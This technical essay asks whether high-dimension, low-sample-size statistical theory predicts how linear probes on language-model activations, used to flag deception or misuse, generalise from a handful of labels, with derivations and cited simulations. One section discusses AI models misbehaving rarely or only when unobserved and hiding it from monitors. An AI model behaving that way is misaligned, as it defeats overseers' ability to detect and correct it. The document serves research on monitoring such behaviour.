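# Does high-dimension, low-sample-size theory predict how linear safety probes generalise from few labels?

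## What is a linear probe, and why does it often have more dimensions than labels?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes the internal numbers of a neural network and predicts some property of the text or image the network is processing. AI safety researchers train probes to flag deceptive answers, requests for help with cyberattacks and other things a developer would want to catch. Probes need almost no extra computation to run, since the network computes the numbers anyway. Google now runs misuse probes on its Gemini models, drawing on research described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026).

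Training a probe takes labelled examples, which are often scarce. The network supplies thousands of numbers per example, but there may be only ten confirmed examples of the behaviour, or even one. Geneticists faced the same problem earlier. A microarray measures the activity of thousands of genes at once, but each measurement was so expensive that most data sets held only tens of samples, or perhaps a low few hundred. Hall, Marron and Neeman (2005), in *Geometric representation of high dimension, low sample size data*, worked out mathematically what such data look like and how classifiers behave on them. The study of such data is called high-dimension, low-sample-size (HDLSS) statistics.

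### From a text to a point in space

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a vector of d numbers for every token. That vector is an activation, and the model's designers fix its width d. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, list the widths of several open models: 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B, 5,376 for Gemma-3-27B and 8,192 for Llama-3.3-70B. (The number before the B gives the model's size in billions of parameters.)

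A message of 200 tokens yields 200 activations at each layer, so a probe that classifies whole messages has to combine them, which is called pooling. The simplest method is to average them. Other methods use only the last token's activation, or score each token separately and take the highest score. McKenzie and colleagues compared six pooling rules on a probe for "high-stakes" conversations, which could lead to significant harm. A learned weighted average performed slightly better than the plain mean, and the last-token rule consistently performed badly. They used activations from layer 31 of 80, which they chose by cross-validation.

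Averaging is also mathematically convenient because the average of the token scores equals the score of the average activation, so a whole message can be treated as a single point in d-dimensional space. This equality does not hold if the highest token score is used instead. Below, "activation" means either the vector for one token or the averaged vector.

The probe itself consists of a weight vector w and a threshold t. It multiplies each coordinate of the activation x by the matching weight and adds up the results:

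score(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

The probe flags the input when the score exceeds t. The points whose score equals t form a hyperplane, a flat surface that cuts the space in two.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes for image networks. Training a probe leaves the network unchanged. In ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, probe error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest layer tested. A later layer cannot contain more information about the picture than an earlier one, but it holds the information in a form that a weighted sum can use more easily. A probe's accuracy on new data measures how well a weighted sum can use that information.

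### Five ways to draw the boundary

Suppose a researcher has n₊ positive examples (the behaviour to detect), n₋ negative ones, and n = n₊ + n₋ in all. Write m₊ and m₋ for the average activation of each class. The mean-difference probe sets

w = m₊ − m₋

and usually puts the threshold at the midpoint between the two means, which amounts to assigning a new activation to whichever mean is closer. There is nothing to tune. If n₊ = 1, the "mean" of the positives is just that one example, with all its accidental features.

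Logistic regression chooses w and an offset b = −t by minimising a loss. With yᵢ = +1 for positives and −1 for negatives, the version with a ridge penalty minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The sum penalises examples that fall on the wrong side of the boundary or only barely on the right side. The last term penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, explain that probes need this penalty because, once a hyperplane separates the training classes perfectly, scaling up its w and b keeps reducing the loss towards zero, so no finite values minimise it. They choose λ using validation data, which are labelled examples kept out of training. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, instead fix the penalty in advance for their main results, arguing that someone with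 only a handful of positive examples could not spare any for validation.

The hard-margin support vector machine (SVM) works only when a hyperplane can separate the two classes, and gives the separating hyperplane with the widest gap to the nearest examples on either side. Hall and colleagues use an equivalent, more geometric description, in which this hyperplane is the perpendicular bisector of the shortest segment between the convex hulls of the two classes. The convex hull of a class is the smallest convex region that contains all its points.

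The penalty strength λ connects these three methods. As λ grows very large, the direction of the ridge logistic weights approaches the mean difference. On separable data, the direction approaches that of the hard-margin SVM as λ shrinks to zero. So setting λ in effect means choosing a point between averaging all the examples and using only those nearest the boundary.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects the mean difference for the spread of the data:

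w = S⁻¹(m₊ − m₋)

Here S is an estimate of Σ, the within-class covariance, a d × d matrix that shows how much each coordinate varies within a class and which coordinates vary together. Multiplying by the inverse of S gives less weight to noisy directions. If both classes are Gaussian with the same, known covariance, no classifier does better than LDA. But with ten examples in two classes and d = 4,096, S has rank at most eight, so it has no inverse. LDA then needs a modification, such as adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to S.

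Nearest neighbour gives a new activation the label of the closest training example. It has no weights and is not a linear probe, but it is a useful comparison because it does not average training examples.

### Ranking and thresholds

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is more practical. It is the share of positives that trigger the alarm when the threshold is set so that, say, 1% of negatives also trigger it.

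AUROC and recall at a fixed false-positive rate can differ widely. McKenzie and colleagues' probes reached a mean AUROC above 0.91 on data unlike their training set, yet the best of them caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate. AUROC averages over all pairs of positive and negative examples, including easy ones, whereas recall at a 1% false-positive rate counts only the positives that score higher than 99% of the negatives.

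AUROC also does not depend on t. Adding 5 to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but a probe with a fixed threshold may then flag everything. A probe can therefore have a good weight vector and a useless threshold. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a similar result for probes that detect harmful requests. Probes trained on a base model kept a similar AUROC on two successor models, although the relevant direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. However, a threshold set on one data set did not transfer to another, and on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold separately, using validation data and weighting false alarms most heavily.

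Setting a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate requires no positives, which helps when they are scarce. It only requires enough negatives to locate the top 1% of their scores. With 1,000 negatives, ten score above the threshold, but with 100, the threshold depends on a single example. The negatives have to come from the setting where the probe will run. They also have to stay out of the training set, because a probe with thousands of weights can push down the scores of the negatives it trains on.

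### Why confirmed deception is rare

Negative examples are easy to find, since nearly any ordinary conversation will do. Tyagi and Heimersheim give two possible reasons why positive examples are scarce. Developers may have trained the behaviour away, or a model may misbehave only rarely, or only when no one is likely to notice. They particularly want monitors to be ready for a model that hides its misbehaviour.

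Even a suspicious transcript can be hard to label as strategic deception, because the label requires claims about what the model believes and wants. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome, and gives examples that are hard to classify. In one test, the prompt casts Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini answers falsely, but it also describes its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as a novelist would, so it is unclear whether it is deceiving anyone. In another, a prompt tells Gemini that it is Qwen, a rival model, and Gemini maintains this so firmly that Smith and colleagues think the prompt changed its belief rather than inducing a lie.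 A model fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever a trigger appears may only be responding by reflex. Smith and colleagues consider it quite possible that current models do not deceive strategically in natural settings, which would leave no natural examples to label.

Researchers work around the shortage of labelled examples by using substitutes. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses falsehoods as the positive class for probes meant to catch sabotage and deception. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write their training examples. Both approaches provide plenty of labels, but the labelled examples only resemble what the probe is meant to detect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) proposes a method for fitting truth probes that requires labelled deceptive examples, and acknowledges that someone monitoring a model not yet caught deceiving may have none.

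A developer can produce examples of human misuse deliberately. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) used automated attackers and purchased data to assemble over a million labelled chunks of conversation. Their classifier, a small recurrent network with about 350,000 parameters, detects 93.1% of harmful chunks at a threshold that flags at most 5% of benign validation conversations. Labelled examples are therefore scarce mostly for misalignment, because a company can pay people to ask for malware but cannot get its own model to deceive sincerely on request.

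Some probes are trained on far more than one label but far fewer than a million. Tyagi and Heimersheim use 1 to 150 positive examples, with 1,750 negatives for spam detection and 340 for dishonesty. *Before the Choice* (2026), which looks for representations of future options in language models, uses 2,625 training examples for 5,376 coordinates and still reports overfitting. In one of its control experiments, the score rose from 0.394 to 0.752 as the training set grew from about 218 examples to 852.

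| Probe | Coordinates (d) | Training labels (n) | n/d |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues, adaptation to deployment data | 8,192 | 32 to 256 | 0.004 to 0.03 |
| Tyagi and Heimersheim, dishonesty | 8,192 | 341 to 490 | 0.04 to 0.06 |
| *Before the Choice* | 5,376 | 2,625 | 0.49 |

Every row has fewer labels than coordinates.

### Why perfect training accuracy comes free

With fewer labels than coordinates, a linear probe can fit its training set perfectly whatever the labels are. For example, if three points in a plane are not all on one line, a straight line can separate the black points from the white ones however they are coloured. This is not always possible with four points. If they are the corners of a square, and only opposite corners share a colour, no straight line separates the colours. In d dimensions, the guarantee holds for at most d + 1 points, which is three in the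 plane.

A probe separates the training examples if some w and t make w·xᵢ − t equal +1 for every positive example and −1 for every negative one. This is a system of n linear equations in d + 1 unknowns. If n is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on), the equations are independent and have a solution for every choice of labels. Data from a continuous distribution are in general position with probability one. With d = 4,096, a probe can therefore separate 4,097 activations labelled at random.

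Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives the exact count, which goes back to the geometer Ludwig Schläfli. Of the 2ⁿ ways to label n points in general position, a hyperplane with a free threshold can separate

2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)]

where C(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from a. For n up to d + 1 the expression equals 2ⁿ, which is every labelling. At n = 2(d + 1) it equals exactly half of them. For d = 4,096 that means 8,194 examples, so even a data set twice as large as the probe has an even chance of fitting random labels without error.

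Cover draws a consequence that matters more for a probe with ten labels, which is that the labels alone don't determine how to classify any new activation. With the new activation added, the eleven points are still separable under any labelling if they are in general position. One hyperplane can therefore fit all ten labels and put the new activation on the positive side, while another fits them equally well and puts it on the negative side. Cover notes that this calculation assumes random labels and ignores both the tendency of real classes to cluster and the tendency of training methods to place the boundary midway between them. Any success a few-label probe has must therefore come from the geometry of the classes and the choice of estimator.

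Alain and Bengio warned that a probe with too many features could fit random labels, which would make its measurements meaningless. The standard safeguard is to test the probe on examples kept out of training. *To See or To Please* (2026) used this safeguard with three models that process both images and text. Its control experiment assigned random labels to 1,000 activations, compressed each activation to 128 coordinates and tested a logistic probe by cross-validation. Average accuracy was between 0.478 and 0.486, which is chance, and no layer of any model exceeded 0.53. The same kind of probe scored at least 0.99 at its best layer when the labels marked whether the model had been shown the actual image.

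Ten labels are barely enough for a held-out test. Holding out four examples leaves six for training and measures accuracy only in steps of 25 percentage points. If only one example is positive, it can't be used for both training and testing. A theory that predicted the probe's error from a few measurable properties of the activations would be very useful when labels are this scarce.

### Three kinds of limit

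Exact error formulas for finite data are rarely tractable, so statisticians study what happens as some quantity grows without bound and hope the result is accurate for the data they have. *Foundational principles for large scale inference* (2015) sorts the literature by which quantity grows, and *Theory of high-dimensional outliers* (2019) does much the same for research on covariance matrices.

In the classical limit, d stays fixed and n goes to infinity. Sample means converge to the true means, S converges to Σ, and LDA works as standard theory describes. A probe would need many times more labels than coordinates to approach this limit.

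In the proportional limit, the number of labels n and the dimension d grow together at a fixed ratio. Because the number of weights to estimate grows with the data, the estimation error does not shrink to zero. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015) reports that some authors name this regime after Andrey Kolmogorov, who is credited with early results from 1967 but apparently never published on the subject. Gao and colleagues use this limit to analyse the ridge logistic probe.

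HDLSS theory centres on the fixed-sample limit, in which the number of examples n stays fixed while the dimension d goes to infinity. Hall and colleagues add that similar arguments work when n also grows, provided that d/n² still goes to infinity. In the fixed-sample limit, information accumulates because each example has more and more coordinates, rather than because there are more examples, as in the classical limit. The theory has to assume that enough of those coordinates carry some signal.

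A probe with d = 4,096 and ten labels has n/d ≈ 0.0024 and d/n² ≈ 41, so the fixed-sample limit is clearly the nearest of the three. It soon stops being the nearest as labels are added, because d/n² drops to 1 at only 64 labels. Adding 1,750 negatives to a handful of positives raises n/d to about 0.43, which looks like the proportional limit for the negative class and the fixed-sample limit for the positive class.

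Counting coordinates may also make the theory seem to fit probes better than it does. The 4,096 numbers in an activation are not independent measurements, and if most of the variation lies in a few directions, the data may behave as though d were far smaller. The theorems describe ten points as the number of dimensions grows without limit, but every real model has a finite width. Can they predict, in numbers, how well a probe trained on ten activations will rank and classify new ones?

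## What happens to classifiers when the dimension grows and the sample stays fixed?

Every coordinate of an activation contributes a little to the distance between two examples, and with thousands of coordinates, the chance variation in those contributions largely averages out. Hall and colleagues built their theory on this averaging. As d grows, a handful of random points approaches a rigid figure whose side lengths depend only on Δ and the traces of the two covariance matrices. Pythagoras's theorem is then enough to work out which new points a classifier gets right.

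### Lengths, distances and angles

The simplest case is a vector of d independent coordinates, each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Its squared length has mean d and standard deviation √(2d), so its length is close to √d, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 however large d is. A typical length is 1.6 ± 0.7 in three dimensions and 64 ± 0.7 in 4,096 dimensions. The spread in 4,096 dimensions is so small relative to the length that nearly all the points lie close to the surface of a sphere.

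The distance between two independent vectors of this kind is close to √(2d), because each coordinate of their difference has variance 2. At d = 4,096 the distance is about 90.5, with a standard deviation of 1. The angle between the vectors is close to 90 degrees. Their dot product has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √d, and dividing it by the two lengths gives a cosine with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. At d = 4,096 this corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.9 degrees in the angle.

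This effect is called distance concentration. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates it with 10,000 distances between Gaussian points. In 300 dimensions, none is below 20 and most are around 25, close to the predicted √600 ≈ 24.5.

Nearest neighbours can remain reliable when all distances are nearly equal, although a little noise can then change which point is closest. In the simulations of *The Curse Revisited* (2021), the relative difference between the closest and the farthest pairs of points vanished under every growth rate tested, yet under some of them a noisy point still had the right nearest neighbour with high probability. The gap between two distances can be tiny compared with the distances themselves but large compared with their random fluctuations, and classification depends on how the gap compares with the fluctuations.

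### Two simplices

Points that are all the same distance from one another are the vertices of a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three points and a regular tetrahedron for four. Since all the distances within a sample approach the same value, the sample approaches the vertices of a regular simplex. Hall and colleagues simulated ten samples of three Gaussian points at each of several dimensions and rotated the triangles to compare them. The triangles had no consistent shape at d = 2, but were roughly equilateral at d = 20 and nearly equilateral at d = 200. Almost all the remaining randomness was in their orientation.

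With two classes there are three kinds of distance. In the limit, the squared distances are:

- between two positives: 2 tr(Σ₊)
- between two negatives: 2 tr(Σ₋)
- between a positive and a negative: tr(Σ₊) + tr(Σ₋) + Δ

Each example differs from its class mean by noise whose squared length is roughly the trace of the class's covariance. The noise vectors are nearly at right angles to each other and to the line between the class means. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between two examples is therefore roughly the sum of their squared noise lengths, plus the squared distance between the means if the examples come from different classes. The positives form one simplex, the negatives form another, and every line joining a positive to a negative has about the same length. With two positives and one negative, the three points form an isosceles triangle.

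If d = 4,096, every coordinate has variance 1 in both classes, and Δ = 400, then two examples of the same class are about 90.5 apart and two of different classes about 92.7. The gap of 2.2 is small, but the distances fluctuate by only about 1. If d quadruples while the average squared mean difference per coordinate stays the same, the gap doubles to 4.4 and the fluctuations stay at about 1. Adding coordinates therefore makes the classes easier to tell apart, as long as the new coordinates separate them as well as the old ones did.

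### What the coordinates have to satisfy

Hall and colleagues' theorem covers much more than Gaussian noise, but it needs several assumptions. The fourth moments of the coordinates must stay below a common bound, which rules out very heavy tails. The average variance per coordinate must converge to a constant in each class as d grows. The average squared mean difference per coordinate, Δ/d, must converge to a positive constant, so Δ must grow in proportion to d.

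The coordinates must also be only weakly dependent. Hall and colleagues treat them as a time series and require the correlation between coordinates, and between simple functions of them, to fade as the coordinates get further apart. This is a natural assumption for a spectrum or an audio signal, but the coordinates of an activation have no meaningful order, so the distance between them means little.

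Ahn, Marron and colleagues (2007), in *The high-dimension, low-sample-size geometric representation holds under mild conditions*, replaced near-independence with a much milder condition on the covariance matrix. Jung and Marron (2009), in *PCA Consistency in High Dimension, Low Sample Size Context*, write it as

tr(Σ²) / tr(Σ)² → 0

The left-hand side is one divided by the effective dimension, so the condition is that the effective dimension grows without bound. The effective dimension matters because it determines how much the angle between two independent noise vectors varies. Their dot product has a standard deviation of √tr(Σ²) and their squared lengths are about tr(Σ), so the cosine of the angle varies by roughly one over the square root of the effective dimension. If all directions have equal variance, the effective dimension is d and the angle varies by 0.9 degrees at d = 4,096, as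 before.

According to Jung and Marron, the condition holds if the i-th largest variance is proportional to 1/i^β with β at most 1, and fails if β is greater than 1. It also fails if the variances decrease exponentially with i, or if a few of them grow at least as fast as d. In that last case, Nakayama (2026) shows in *Asymptotic Properties of Support Vector Machines in High-Dimension, Low-Sample-Size Settings* that the points approach a random arrangement instead of a fixed simplex.

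A pattern can satisfy the condition in the limit and still be far from the limit at a realistic width. At d = 4,096, the effective dimension is about 1,800 with β = 1/2 but only about 48 with β = 1, where angles vary by roughly 8 degrees. Both patterns satisfy the condition, but the simplex describes the data well only when β = 1/2. For a probe, the measured effective dimension is more informative than whether the condition holds.

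A condition on the covariance is also not quite enough. Shen, Shen and colleagues (2016), in *The Statistics and Mathematics of High Dimension Low Sample Size Asymptotics*, credit the statistician John Kent with a counterexample. A coin is tossed for each example, and its noise has standard deviation 1 for heads and, say, 2 for tails. The coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variances, so the effective dimension equals d. Yet at d = 4,096 half the examples have length 64 and the other half 128, and the distances between them take three values. The coordinates are dependent because a single coin toss sets the scale of all of them. Ahn and colleagues ruled this out with an extra assumption, such as Gaussian data. Jung and Marron instead require weak dependence among the principal components, under some ordering.

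### When the mean-difference probe succeeds

Now suppose a new positive example x arrives. The mean-difference probe compares its distances to m₊ and m₋.

In the limit, x is at squared distance 2 tr(Σ₊) from every positive training example. The squared distance from a vertex of the positive simplex to its centre m₊ is tr(Σ₊)(1 − 1/n₊). The points x, m₊ and any positive training example form a right-angled triangle with the right angle at m₊, so subtracting gives

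‖x − m₊‖² = 2 tr(Σ₊) − tr(Σ₊)(1 − 1/n₊) = tr(Σ₊) + tr(Σ₊)/n₊

The same steps for the negative class give

‖x − m₋‖² = Δ + tr(Σ₊) + tr(Σ₋)/n₋

The term tr(Σ₊) is the noise of the new example itself. It appears in both distances and cancels, which is why the probe can succeed even when the noise is many times larger than Δ. The terms divided by n₊ and n₋ are the noise left in the training means after averaging. The probe classifies the new positive correctly if

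Δ > tr(Σ₊)/n₊ − tr(Σ₋)/n₋

For a new negative, the two terms on the right swap places. At least one of the two right-hand sides is zero or negative, so in the limit the probe always gets at least one class right. It gets both right, with a probability that approaches 1, if

Δ > |tr(Σ₊)/n₊ − tr(Σ₋)/n₋|

If Δ is smaller than this difference, the probe assigns every new example to the class with the smaller value of tr(Σ)/n. Averaging leaves so much noise in the other class's mean that even new members of that class are closer to the wrong mean.

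For example, suppose d is 4,096, the variance per coordinate is 2 for the positives and 1 for the negatives, and each class has five training examples. The traces are 8,192 and 4,096, so Δ must exceed 1,638 − 819 = 819, which is a typical difference of 0.45 per coordinate. With equal variances and equal class sizes, the right-hand side is zero, and any Δ that grows in proportion to d is enough. Unequal class sizes can make the right-hand side large even when the variances are equal.

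When the condition fails, the weight vector is still good. Measured from the threshold, the score of an example is half of ‖x − m₋‖² − ‖x − m₊‖². Substituting the distances above gives

- new positives: ½(Δ + B)
- new negatives: ½(−Δ + B)

where B = tr(Σ₋)/n₋ − tr(Σ₊)/n₊. The positives score higher than the negatives by Δ whatever B is. In the limit the AUROC is therefore 1 even when the probe labels everything negative. B is the threshold bias, and it moves both classes by the same amount.

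### Why nearest neighbour needs more

Nearest neighbour compares single training examples instead of means, so nothing reduces their noise. A new positive is at squared distance 2 tr(Σ₊) from every positive and tr(Σ₊) + tr(Σ₋) + Δ from every negative. Both classes come out right in the limit if

Δ > |tr(Σ₊) − tr(Σ₋)|

Otherwise every new example goes to the class with the smaller trace. In the example with variances 2 and 1, Δ must exceed 4,096 instead of 819.

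The nearest-neighbour condition does not depend on the sample sizes. In the limit, all the positives are at the same distance from the new point, so adding more positives gives no closer neighbour. For the mean-difference probe with n examples in each class, the required Δ is n times smaller. Nearest neighbour has an advantage when the variances are equal and only the class sizes differ, because it then requires only Δ > 0, while the mean-difference probe requires a larger Δ.

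### How large d has to be in simulations

Hall and colleagues tested these conditions on Gaussian data with 16 training examples per class and per-coordinate variances of 20 and 4. They varied the separation √(Δ/d), the typical difference between the class means in one coordinate, and averaged the errors over 1,000 repetitions, each with 100 new examples per class. In theory, the error should fall suddenly at a separation of √(20/16 − 4/16) = 1 for the SVM and the mean-difference rule, and at √(20 − 4) = 4 for nearest neighbour. Below its threshold, each classifier should assign every example to the class with variance 4, so its error should be one half.

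At d = 1,000 the errors fell sharply at the predicted separations, but at d = 10 and d = 100 they fell more gradually. A second experiment used two examples of one class and five of the other, with variance 1 in both, and included distance-weighted discrimination (DWD), a linear classifier designed for this kind of data.

| Training examples | Variance per coordinate | Method | Predicted separation at which error falls |
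|---|---|---|---|
| 16 and 16 | 20 and 4 | SVM, mean difference, DWD | 1 |
| 16 and 16 | 20 and 4 | Nearest neighbour | 4 |
| 2 and 5 | 1 and 1 | SVM, mean difference | 0.55 |
| 2 and 5 | 1 and 1 | DWD | 0.77 |

In the second experiment, at d = 1,000 and small separations, the error on the two-example class rose to 1 while the error on the five-example class fell to 0. The SVM and the mean-difference rule gave almost identical results, and DWD was clearly worse, as the theory predicts.

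The simulated data had 1,000 dimensions, fewer than the 4,096 or more of the models described earlier, which is encouraging. But the coordinates were independent and equally variable within each class, so the effective dimension was also 1,000. We cannot tell from these simulations how sharp the change would be for data with as many dimensions but a much smaller effective dimension.

### Why different methods agree

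The SVM looks for the two closest points in the convex hulls of the classes, and nothing in that description mentions a mean. In the limit, however, the convex hulls are the two simplices. Any point in the positive hull is a weighted average of the positives with weights aᵢ that sum to 1, and any point in the negative hull has similar weights bⱼ. Because the noise vectors are at right angles, the squared distance between two such points is

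Δ + tr(Σ₊) Σᵢ aᵢ² + tr(Σ₋) Σⱼ bⱼ²

If a set of numbers has a fixed total, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal. The closest points are therefore the two centres, m₊ and m₋. *Outliers and the Hard-Margin Linear SVM in High-Dimension, Low-Sample-Size Settings* (Nakayama, 2026) gives the solution in this form, with equal weight on every example within a class. All the training examples become support vectors, so each one helps fix the boundary, whereas in low dimensions only a few usually do.

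In the limit, the other linear methods also give the mean difference. Ridge logistic regression depends on the examples only through their dot products, which become the same for every positive and likewise for every negative, so it weights the examples within each class equally, whatever the penalty λ. Its unpenalised offset makes the total weights of the two classes equal, so the direction is m₊ − m₋. LDA with a small multiple of the identity added to S gives the same direction, because all variation within the classes is perpendicular to the line joining the means. The choice of λ therefore affects the direction only to the extent that real data depart from the simplex.

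The methods differ away from the limit. Hall and colleagues point out that random errors in the SVM's boundary come from the most extreme examples, while the mean difference averages the errors of all the examples. In another simulation with 25 examples per class, the SVM had slightly higher error than the mean difference and DWD, and nearest neighbour had much higher error than all three. Averaging is a reason to prefer the mean difference with a handful of labels, but only if the data are reasonably close to the simplex. When the data fit Hall and colleagues' conditions poorly, the SVM can do better than DWD.

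Nakayama's formulas suggest that there is also little risk of one odd training example dominating the SVM's boundary when the noise is large. Suppose d = 4,096, all variances are 1, Δ = 400 and each class has five ordinary examples. One class also has a sixth, ambiguous example whose mean is halfway between the class means. The SVM gives that example about 20% of its class's weight, against 17% for a plain average of six. Its mean is closer to the opposite class, but it has as much noise as the other examples, which keeps it far from that class.

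### Distance-weighted discrimination

DWD chooses the hyperplane that minimises the sum of 1/rᵖ over the training examples, where r is an example's distance from the hyperplane and p is a positive number chosen in advance. Examples close to the hyperplane have the most influence, but every example has some.

In the limit the DWD hyperplane is also at right angles to the line joining the class means, so its direction is again the mean difference. All the positives are then at one distance r₊ from the hyperplane and all the negatives at another distance r₋. Minimising n₊/r₊ᵖ + n₋/r₋ᵖ while r₊ + r₋ stays fixed gives

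r₊/r₋ = (n₊/n₋)^(1/(p+1))

When the classes are the same size, the DWD hyperplane is halfway between them, and DWD coincides with the SVM and the mean-difference rule. If the sizes differ, the hyperplane moves towards the smaller class. With two examples in one class, five in the other and p = 1, it is 1.6 times as far from the larger class as from the smaller. As p grows, this ratio approaches 1 and DWD approaches the SVM.

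### Data piling

Statisticians designed DWD to avoid a problem called data piling, which affects the SVM in high dimensions. Many of the training examples land on just two points, one for each class, when projected onto the SVM's weight vector. Qiao and Zhang (2013), in *Flexible High-dimensional Classification Machines and Their Asymptotic Properties*, trace this to the SVM's loss function, which drops to zero once an example reaches the margin. Pushing an example past the margin doesn't lower the loss any further, so many examples end up exactly on it. DWD's loss never reaches zero and keeps falling as an example gets farther from the boundary.

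Qiao and Zhang consider piling a sign of overfitting, because a small change to one of the piled examples can rotate the boundary. In ten simulated data sets with 12 variables and 120 examples per class, the total variance of the SVM's directions was about 15 times that of DWD's. These data sets had far more labels than a few-label setting, so the result shows how sensitive the SVM can be but doesn't estimate how much probes would vary.

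As shown earlier, with so few labels some weight vector always gives every positive example one score and every negative example another, so the training examples fall into two piles. The direction with the largest gap between the piles is the maximal data piling direction. In *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*, Carmichael and Marron (2017) prove that the hard-margin SVM has the same direction as the mean difference only if both equal the maximal data piling direction. This happens when the data form a perfect simplex, but in any real data set the three directions match only approximately, and the SVM's direction is the maximal data piling direction of its support vectors alone.

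Piling in the training set is almost no evidence about new data, since it happens even with random labels. Kim, Ahn and Jung (2022), in *Double Data Piling for Heterogeneous Covariance Models*, studied when new examples pile up too. Along the maximal data piling direction, new examples also approach two points as d grows if no direction's variance grows as fast as d, and otherwise they stay spread out.

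Even without such a direction, the training gap can be misleading. With five examples per class, d = 4,096, unit variances and Δ = 400, the two training means are √(Δ + tr(Σ₊)/n₊ + tr(Σ₋)/n₋) ≈ 45 apart. When new examples are projected onto the same line, the class centres are only about 9 apart. The other 36 units come from noise in the ten training examples, which is also part of the weight vector. The gap between training scores is therefore a very poor guide to how well a probe will separate new activations, or to where its threshold should go.

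### When only a few coordinates differ

All these results require Δ to grow in proportion to d. If only a fixed number of coordinates discriminate between the classes, Δ stays constant while every new coordinate adds noise. Hall and colleagues call the resulting behaviour degenerate because any conventional classifier eventually assigns a new example without regard to its true class. If tr(Σ₊)/n₊ and tr(Σ₋)/n₋ differ by an amount that grows with d, the difference eventually exceeds Δ and the mean-difference probe assigns every example to one class. If the two terms are exactly equal, random fluctuations determine the class it assigns.

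Rotating the axes can turn a large difference in one coordinate into small differences in all of them without changing any distance. The number of coordinates that differ between the classes therefore doesn't matter in itself. A concept that a model represents along a single direction can meet the theory's conditions, as long as Δ is large enough compared with the noise.

Proportional growth turns out to be more than is necessary when the two classes have the same noise. Hall, Pittelkow and Ghosh (2008), in *Theoretical measures of relative performance of classifiers for high dimensional data*, compared the squared distances from a new example to one training example of each class. Their difference averages Δ in favour of the correct class. Its random part has a standard deviation that grows like √d, unless Δ itself grows faster than d. So with fixed sample sizes, the SVM, DWD and nearest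 neighbour all succeed in the limit exactly when

Δ/√d → ∞

With Gaussian noise of variance 1, the standard deviation is √(12d + 8Δ), or at least 222 at d = 4,096. If the classes differed in a single coordinate, their means would need to be about 15 standard deviations apart in that coordinate just for Δ to match the noise. Averaging over more training examples lowers the figure but does not change the growth rate that the limit requires.

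Hall and colleagues simulated classification with 25 examples per class. The class means were 4.4 apart in one coordinate and equal in all the others, so Δ stayed at 19.4 as dimensions were added. That is about six times √d at d = 10 but only half of √d at d = 1,600. Every method's error rose with the dimension, even though the coordinate that separated the classes was still there.

If the classes differ in only a few coordinates, a classifier can do better by discarding the others. Hall, Pittelkow and Ghosh analyse a classifier that sets every coordinate below a high threshold to zero before measuring distances. It can succeed where the ordinary methods fail, because it removes most of the noise and keeps the few large values that carry the signal. But this advantage depends on the choice of axes, and disappears if a rotation spreads the difference evenly over all the coordinates.

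## What error rate does the theory give for a handful of examples?

In the fixed-sample limit, the mean-difference probe ranks new examples perfectly if Δ grows fast enough. A real probe has a finite number of coordinates and usually does worse. If the two classes have the same covariance Σ, a short calculation gives an approximate AUROC for any dimension and class sizes.

### Deriving the AUROC

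Let μ be the true difference between the class means, so that Δ = ‖μ‖². The training means miss the true means by random amounts, which makes the weight vector

w = m₊ − m₋ = μ + ε

where ε is the noise left over from the training examples. Averaging n examples divides their covariance by n, and the covariances of two independent averages add up, so ε has covariance Σ(1/n₊ + 1/n₋).

Now draw one new positive and one new negative at random. Their scores differ by w·μ on average. Each score varies around its class average with variance wᵀΣw, so the difference between the two scores has variance 2wᵀΣw. A score adds up thousands of small contributions, which makes it roughly normal unless a few of them dominate. The probability that the positive scores higher is then

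AUROC ≈ Φ( w·μ / √(2wᵀΣw) )

This applies to one particular trained probe. For a typical probe, replace w·μ and wᵀΣw by their averages over all possible training sets. The average of w·μ is Δ, because ε averages to zero. The average of wᵀΣw is μᵀΣμ plus the average of εᵀΣε, which equals tr(Σ²)(1/n₊ + 1/n₋). The result is

AUROC ≈ Φ( Δ / √(2[μᵀΣμ + tr(Σ²)(1/n₊ + 1/n₋)]) )

The numerator Δ is the average gap between the scores of the two classes. The term μᵀΣμ, called signal-noise overlap, measures how much new examples vary along the true difference between the class means. More labels do not reduce it.

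The training noise term, tr(Σ²)(1/n₊ + 1/n₋), is the variance of the dot product between a new example's noise and ε. Doubling both class sizes halves this term. The factor of 2 appears because AUROC compares two new examples, each with its own noise.

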